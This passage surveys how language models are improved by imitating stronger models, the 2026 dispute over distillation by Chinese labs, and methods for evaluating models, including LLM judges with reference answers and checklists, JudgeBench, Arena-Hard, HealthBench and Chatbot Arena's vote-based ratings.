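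Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no fine-tuning in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and as few as three sample exchanges before the user's question. The sample answers are well organized and polite, and a base model answers in the same style. With strong base models, GPT-4 rated the results about as highly as answers from the corresponding chat models, and sometimes higher.

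The researchers also compared Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model with its base model one token at a time. Given the same preceding text, the chat model chose the base model's most probable token about 78% of the time and one of its three most probable tokens about 92% of the time. Many of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as those in greetings, transitions and disclaimers.

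A few tokens can still reverse an answer, as the word "not" does. GPT-4 also judged the URIAL answers, and the False Promise study gives good reason not to treat such ratings as proof of accuracy. But URIAL shows that a base model can imitate a helpful assistant without changing its parameters, which makes it less surprising that crowd workers liked models with so little extra training.

### Imitating the steps as well as the answer

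For *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft changed what the teacher models wrote by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain how they reached their answers, often step by step. It then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4.

Orca scored 49.7% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna-13B. The gap with Vicuna probably exaggerates the benefit of explanations, because Orca's developers used no solved examples in their tests. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave three to a similar ShareGPT-trained model, it scored 40.4%. Still, Orca matched the model it imitated on a test that doesn't reward style. It was trained on around 70 times as many examples as ShareGPT-Mix contained, which fits the earlier warning about how much data broad imitation would need.

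The gains were much larger in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek used R1 to help create about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. People usually call this distillation, although the term first meant training a smaller model to match a larger one's full set of token probabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME (a high-school math competition), MATH and GPQA.

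| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek reported that GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME, so even the smallest of these models beat one of OpenAI's best models of 2024 on that test. A confident tone can't raise an AIME score, because the answers are numbers that a program can check.

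DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from R1. That model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The distilled model had learned something from R1's examples that the other model didn't discover through its own attempts, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek gave it.

A written solution to a math problem shows the steps to the answer, and a model that learns to predict those steps can use them on new problems. Developers can also discard solutions that end in the wrong answer. But if a model never learned a fact, such as the year a movie came out, it usually can't work it out by reasoning.

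The scores fit this explanation. From the 32-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion one, accuracy falls by about 10 points on MATH but by 28 on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. The smallest model scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of knowledge recall. Yet voters comparing GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini directly preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, so human votes can still make two models look closer than a knowledge test does.

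Much of the False Promise paper's thesis still holds, though its title now seems too sweeping. A modest amount of general chat data teaches a model ChatGPT's style much faster than ChatGPT's knowledge, and the base model limits how much fine-tuning can achieve. People and LLM judges can miss the difference between style and knowledge. But imitation can transfer real skill when there are enough examples that show how to do the work. The paper allowed for this, both in its Natural Questions results and in its warning that better data collection methods might change its conclusions.

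### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Small groups that trained models on OpenAI's output in 2023 faced no real consequences under its terms. By 2026, governments were in dispute over the practice.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, much as Orca's developers had asked GPT-4 for explanations. Anthropic argued that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

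In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

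The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports. Chinese officials later defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July. But some use of American models is public. In one paper Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

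In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers Anthropic's figure of 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek too small to have much effect on training. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least 400 times as much text as Vicuna's full dataset. Lambert thinks this could meaningfully improve a model, but doesn't consider it crucial. Turning another model's answers into useful training data is difficult, and training on them sometimes makes a model worse.

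The main technical argument against distillation being decisive is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. A developer can't simply replace those attempts with Claude's answers. Distillation mostly provides examples for an earlier stage, and Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with no such examples, using only reinforcement learning on a base model. He expects that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much, since they could also pay experts in China to write examples.

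DeepSeek's own comparison complicates this argument, because reinforcement learning alone worked well on its very large base model but left the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far behind the distilled one. A developer with only smaller models or little computing power would therefore lose more without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms.

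The three US agencies state that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect on K3. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 has a similar timing problem. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3, so those two models could only have helped with later versions.

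Epoch AI's estimates suggest that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow the roughly tenfold gap between some Chinese companies and the leading American ones, but probably not close it. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and the savings varied widely between tests. They were much larger on MATH than on GPQA, so a developer that chose favorable benchmarks could appear to have caught up more than it had.

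Most participants in the dispute have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Beren's company, Zyphra, uses distillation itself, and Lambert has worked on open models trained partly on other models' output. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate seems more plausible than either extreme. The volume of requests is too large for distillation to be only a minor convenience, but a count of requests can't show that it is the main reason for China's progress. A better test would be to train the same base model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results on questions with known answers.

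## Judging hard questions with reference answers and checklists

LMSYS had named code and math as GPT-4's weak points as a judge. Questions in both have right answers, so researchers can find a judge's mistakes without asking people what they prefer. Zheng and colleagues did this with MT-Bench's math questions and found that GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to problems it could solve.

### The bookshop question

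In one question, a man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $280, and GPT-4 gave that answer when Zheng and colleagues asked it directly. They then had it judge two answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the books cost $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that these add up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

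The likely cause is that a judge's prompt includes the answers it is grading. Seeing $295 there probably made GPT-4 more likely to finish the sum with that number. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a logic question about the prices of apples, oranges and bananas. It accepted two answers of "false" when the conclusion was true, although it answered "true" when asked the question separately.

To see how common this was, Zheng and colleagues took ten math questions that LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had answered. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, but GPT-4 could still see the two answers and often copied their mistakes into its own solution. In a third version, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers,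 and the researchers added this solution to the judge's prompt as a reference, which cut the number to 3.

Ten questions are enough to show that the ordinary prompt was poor, but too few to show that giving the judge a reference answer is better than having it solve the problem first, because the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

The reference answer helped because GPT-4 had solved the problem before the wrong answers could influence it, and then only had to compare results. It gave GPT-4 no new knowledge, since GPT-4 had written it.

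### Wrong and incomplete references

If the judge can't solve the problem, its reference answer will be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when a judge is confident in its own wrong answer, it uses that answer as a reference and marks down correct ones. The paper recommends the method mainly for judges that are already accurate in the subject.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete, for example when it gives only one of several acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge checked 624 answers to factual questions against references. It wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Its acceptances were therefore reliable, but its rejections were much less so.

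Judges don't always follow the reference, either. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones. If the real answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the substitute might be another goalkeeper or someone with no connection to football. They wrote one answer that matched the real reference and one that matched the substitute, then had 13 judges grade both answers against each reference. These are some results for science questions with randomly chosen substitutes:

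| Judge | Accuracy with the real reference | Accuracy with the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o scored about 50%, the same as a judge that rejected every answer would. The most common mistake across the judges was to reject an answer that matched the substitute. The problem almost disappeared when the substitute agreed with the judge's own answer.

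Some prompts are written to prevent this. The *VerifyBench* (2025) prompt instructs the judge to check only whether the final results agree and not to verify the answer itself. But Lee and colleagues found that neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. The two strongest results in the table come from models that reason before answering.

A judge that ignores a reference can be useful when the reference is wrong. But a reference may also conflict with the judge's knowledge because the facts have changed since the judge was trained, and the judge may then reject an up-to-date answer.

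### JudgeBench

Most tests of LLM judges in 2023 measured agreement with people, who also make mistakes on hard questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used objectively correct answers instead. The researchers started with difficult exam, logic, math and coding questions whose answers a program could check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs, of which 154 tested knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 math and 42 coding.

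GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge can't pick the right one by recognizing a better model's style. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could have used the format as a clue.

Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and got credit for picking the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a stronger one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50%, which is correct for a judge that guesses once and sticks to its choice. A judge that guesses anew each time would pick the right answer twice in only 25% of cases. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat better than a coin flip, but still far too unreliable to grade such questions.

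GPT-4o scored low mainly because it couldn't reliably solve the questions. When Tan and colleagues asked it to answer them directly, it got 54.6% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Judging was easier than solving for math, where GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the problems. Judging was harder for code, where it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%, possibly because finding a subtle bug in someone else's program can take more work than writing a new program.

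The model that wrote the pairs is also at a disadvantage when judging them, since they come from questions that were difficult for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs of its own answers. But GPT-4o scored only 53.9% on Claude's pairs, so judging its own work doesn't explain its low score.

Reasoning models have since raised the scores a great deal.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Tested by |
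| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | Li, Miao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Subramanian |

The newer results come from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026). Li, Miao and colleagues showed each pair in only one order, and Subramanian averaged over the two orders. Both methods are more lenient than the older scoring, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but this can't account for most of a gain of over 35 points. Subramanian scored both GPT-5.6 results the same way, and reasoning added almost 9 points.

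Claude Opus 5.5's score of 94.7% may not carry over to judging answers at the limit of its own ability, because the pairs contain mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, on questions that current models can mostly solve. A new set made from a 2026 model's mistakes would probably be much harder for that model to judge, as the pairs made from Claude's answers were for Claude.

### From MT-Bench to Arena-Hard

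The stronger prompt that Tan and colleagues used came from Arena-Hard, which researchers at UC Berkeley had built because MT-Bench no longer separated the best models. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, so better models could not score much higher, and with only 80 questions, its scores had wide margins of error.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested how well MT-Bench distinguished 20 leading models. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model's score and defined separability as the share of model pairs whose intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 43 of the 190 pairs, or 22.6%. For the other 147, a developer couldn't be confident from these scores which model was better.

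Arena-Hard's questions came from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. The researchers removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that weren't in English, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, as well as topics with a low average. This removed messages such as "hi". They then chose 250 topics at random and took two prompts from each.

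Every model answers the same 500 prompts, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline answer from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It sees every pair in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts, which costs about $20. A statistical model based on the same curve as Elo ratings turns these verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

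Li, Chiang and colleagues also measured how well the benchmark agrees with Chatbot Arena's ranking, taking uncertainty into account. A pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark and the public votes both separate the two models with confidence and rank the same one higher, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. The agreement score is the average over all pairs.

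| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of models separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The rank correlations hardly differ, although MT-Bench left most pairs undecided, because a rank correlation treats a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of two points. The agreement figures can't be averages over all 190 pairs, because the votes separated only 85.8% of them and such an average couldn't be higher than that. The figures probably leave out the other pairs.

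Some of Arena-Hard's advantage comes from using 500 questions instead of 80, which should shrink the margins of error by a factor of about 2.5. Choosing hard questions also helped. In a second experiment, 250 WildChat prompts selected by the same method separated 86.7% of model pairs and had an agreement score of 88.6%, compared with 75.6% and 36.4% for 250 random prompts.

Arena-Hard's results depend heavily on the judge. Agreement with the public votes fell from 90.9% to 66.7% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge. According to *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the prompts are also unbalanced, with more than 57% about writing or fixing code.

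A judge is most likely to miss errors on users' hardest prompts. JudgeBench found that GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, did little better than chance on hard pairs of answers. Arena-Hard's ranking could still be sound, because its judge was GPT-4 Turbo and most real pairs are easier than JudgeBench's. But the ranking's agreement with public votes can't confirm this, since the voters and the judge may make the same mistakes.

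### Checklists

Many requests have no reference answer but still have requirements that a judge can check. In checklist grading, an expert or a model writes criteria for each question, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The answer's score is usually the total points for the criteria it meets.

WildBench uses a looser version, a checklist of five to ten questions for each of its 1,024 tasks from WildChat. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist covers whether the essay is long enough, poetic in its language and clearly structured, and whether it includes the data and historical references.

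In WildBench, GPT-4 Turbo reads the checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10 rather than adding up points. The pairwise version of the prompt, which *WildFeedback* (2024) reproduces, tells the judge to use the checklist but not to limit its assessment to it. When Lin, Deng and colleagues removed the checklists, the correlation between WildBench scores and Chatbot Arena ratings fell only from 0.925 to 0.905. With so few models in the comparison, a difference this small could be due to chance.

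OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does add up points. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or about ten per conversation, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes. The benchmark involved 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Some criteria have negative points, for things an answer shouldn't do. The score for a conversation is

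score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's face is drooping and his speech is slurred, and asks whether he should lie down. A model tells her to call an ambulance because this may be a stroke, and to give him an aspirin while she waits. Aspirin can be dangerous if bleeding caused the stroke, so the checklist includes a penalty for recommending it.

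| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call emergency services immediately | 10 | yes | 10 |
| Explains that the symptoms may indicate a stroke | 6 | yes | 6 |
| Advises noting when the symptoms began | 4 | no | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin before a medical assessment | −8 | yes | −8 |

The answer gets 8 of 20 points, or 40%. Without the aspirin, it would have scored 80%. A reader comparing two answers might well have preferred the one with aspirin because it offered something useful to do.

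Penalties can strongly affect rankings. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical tests by the company micro1, one on pathology reports and one on clinical-trial documents. In both, penalties for adding unsupported information accounted for most of the gap between the leading models.

### Agreement with physicians

When answers meet most of the criteria, raw agreement can look high by chance, so researchers often use macro-F1 instead. For each verdict, they compute

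F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the criteria actually met that the judge found. They do the same for "not met" and average the two results. If answers meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that always says "met" gets 0.89 for that verdict and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

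GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, close to the physicians' agreement with each other. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes and was never in the bottom third. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test on 29,511 verdicts with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Gemma scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues.

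By this measure, the judges were about as good as another physician. But 0.672 is far from perfect agreement, so graders can interpret even a fairly specific criterion differently. Judges with similar macro-F1 scores can also differ in strictness. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the general ones. *MeditronFO* therefore compares only models graded by the same judge.

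*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians, 90 in one and 45 in the other, mark answers from 23 model runs on 250 cases, with up to 30 criteria per answer. On 82,500 verdicts set aside for testing, GPT-5.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.759 against the two groups. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, did slightly better at 0.777, and a judge trained for the benchmark reached 0.826. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left out something important, such as when to go to an emergency room or who shouldn't take a drug. One physician may consider such advice implied, while another wants it written down.

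*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting the criteria more clearly, without using human labels, made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. The judges' interpretations of the criteria had apparently become more alike without becoming closer to people's.

### Checking criteria instead of choosing a favorite

MT-Bench's prompt had GPT-4 pick the better answer and left it to decide how much accuracy, depth and creativity should count. HealthBench's judge checks narrower criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, so the people who write the criteria make many of the difficult judgments.

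Li, Miao and colleagues found evidence that such narrow tasks are much easier for some judges. They tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed verdict but writes no text, so it can't work through a problem in writing. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when the text contained the evidence for a verdict, as when checking whether a source supported an answer. On logic puzzles, where the judge had to work out the result, Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%.

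Subramanian tried to close this gap with references and checklists. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question. For the checklists, each judge answered six general questions, including whether the answer was correct, and three to six that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for the prompt. These are the JudgeBench results for three models of Jev's type:

| Judge | Direct comparison | Checklist | With a reference |
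| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 84.3% | 93.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

The reference answer brought d1-ultra and Jev close to Claude Opus 5.5's 94.7%, while the checklist hardly helped, because a judge that can't solve a problem can't tell whether to tick "correct". Checklists were more useful on LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions. They raised the scores of four of the weaker judges by 8 to 17 points there, but the five strongest judges did not improve significantly.

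Judging with a reference can also be much cheaper than using a reasoning judge, because one reference can be used to judge any number of answers. When the task was to pick a correct answer from 16, GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded 91.2% of the time and cost about 8 cents per question. Jev with a reference succeeded 90.8% of the time and cost half a cent per question.

But a reference answer doesn't always help. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, adding a reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, and three of the other four strongest judges also did worse. A likely reason is that the judge was asked only whether the final answers agreed, which doesn't help much when several are correct or the question has no single answer.

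Checklists cover more of what makes an answer good, but their scores depend on choices that the judge can't correct. If the physician in the aspirin example had set the penalty at 2 points instead of 8, the same answer would have scored 70% instead of 40%. If the checklist had left out aspirin, the answer would have scored 80%, even if the judge marked every criterion correctly.

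## Public votes in Chatbot Arena as the reference standard

A judge can use reference answers and checklists to assess a response, but they don't show whether people will like it. Finding that out requires asking people, and a single study soon goes out of date. The 58 raters behind MT-Bench compared six models that are all now obsolete. LMSYS was already collecting votes continuously through Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone could try two chat models for free and vote for the better one. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all checked their LLM judges against the site's ranking.

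### One prompt, two models and a vote

Chatbot Arena opened on April 24, 2023, less than four weeks after Vicuna's release. A visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS ignored votes cast after the names appeared, and later filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its developer.

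Users of the Arena wrote the questions and judged the answers, both of which GPT-4 had done for Vicuna's announcement. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* after a week, using 4,700 votes on nine open models. Vicuna-13B came first with an Elo rating of 1169, Koala-13B second with 1082, and LLaMA-13B second to last with 932. These ratings predict that Vicuna would beat LLaMA about 80% of the time. The voters therefore agreed with GPT-4 that Vicuna was better, but by a smaller margin, since GPT-4 had preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of its own questions.

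GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 joined a week later, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). *Chatbot Arena*, a paper about the site by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024.

### From votes to a ranking

At first, LMSYS updated the models' Elo ratings after every vote, as in chess, so the final ratings depended on the order of the votes. Suppose two models, A and B, start with equal ratings and the step size is 32. If A wins five votes in a row and B wins the next five, B finishes about 50 points ahead, even though each won half the votes.

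Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. A chat model with fixed parameters does neither, and LMSYS had the full record of votes. It initially dealt with the problem by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, for reasons given in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on the site. This gives each chat model a strength ξ and predicts

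P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B)).

The curve is the same as Elo's in different units, with one unit of ξ equal to about 174 Elo points. A program finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable, rather than adjusting the ratings after each vote as Elo does, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

In an invented example, model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 75 of 100 against model C. A and C have not been compared directly. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 75 to 25, or 3. In the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. With C's rating fixed at 1000, B gets 1191 and A gets 1261.

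Now A and C meet 100 times, and A wins only 70. No set of three ratings can match all the results, so the program settles on a compromise:

| Pair | Actual result | Best-fitting prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 55.4% |
| B against C | 75% | 70.4% |
| A against C | 70% | 74.6% |

The ratings are now 1188 for A, 1150 for B and 1000 for C. Each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 130 for A, 115 for B and 55 for C. B's lead over C has shrunk by 41 points, even though none of the new votes involved B. Every rating depends on the other models' results, including those of models that have since left the site.

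LMSYS also calculated a confidence interval for each rating. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models often share a rank.

The rating method assumes that a model stays the same, so LMSYS began rating different versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. LMSYS couldn't tell whether people really preferred the older version or whether the voters and their prompts had changed.

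### GPT-4, the voters and the experts

To see how well LLM judges matched the voters, Zheng and colleagues took about 3,000 single-turn votes from the Arena's first 30,000 and had three models judge the same answers.

| Judge | Agreement with voters, including ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
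| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

GPT-4 and the voters picked opposite winners in about 8% of all comparisons. In another 28%, only one of them picked a winner. As on MT-Bench, GPT-4's main advantage over the other judges was that it reached a clear verdict more often.

Each Arena conversation has only one voter, so these votes can't show how often two people would have agreed. Chiang and colleagues therefore had graduate students, as experts, judge 160 battles again. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time and with the voters 72.8% and 77.8% of the time. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time and with the voters 73.8% and 83.1% of the time.

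The voters did fairly well, considering that nobody paid them or asked them to check anything. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

### What the votes measure

Unlike a static benchmark, the Arena constantly gets new questions that people wanted to ask. But its voters are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. These conversations are a reasonable sample of how people test chatbots, but a poor sample of how lawyers or nurses use them at work.

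The questions also vary greatly in difficulty. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. GPT-4's overall rating therefore depends partly on how many voters ask about each topic.

Some people don't vote in good faith. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical filter for catching them on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed nonsense or sent messages such as "hi" over and over. At its stricter setting, the filter wrongly flagged one normal user, but it missed 12 of the 25 others.

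Voters on the site don't have to know the right answer. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluation data, so it has an interest in finding fault with free votes. Its figure is also far above the 17% to 27% disagreement between voters and experts in Chiang and colleagues' study. However, that study compared models of quite different strength, which should be easier to judge.

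Voters have also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among both returning voters and newcomers, and the trend remained after controls for the language and difficulty of the prompts.

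Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Because voters' standards have risen, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024. Votes can still rank models, though, because the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

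The top spot in the ranking can be less stable than the ranking as a whole. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

### The style correction of 2024

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several larger models in Chatbot Arena that many people considered better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared its battles with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused more requests.

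LMSYS responded that August by adding style to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features of an answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The corrected prediction is

P(A beats B) = logistic[(ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄],

where each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the votes. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their sum, then puts all four features on a common scale. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the first step gives a difference of 0.02. For 20 and 40 tokens it gives 0.33, because a reader would notice those 20 extra tokens much more.

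The program estimates the ξ and γ values together, but the ranking uses only ξ. The γ for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so formatting had little effect of its own once the regression included length. If the common scale sets each feature's standard deviation to 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

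These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, another small model, were tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correction moved them well below it but left first place unchanged. LMSYS acknowledged that this correction, like AlpacaEval's length correction, can take away credit for useful detail.

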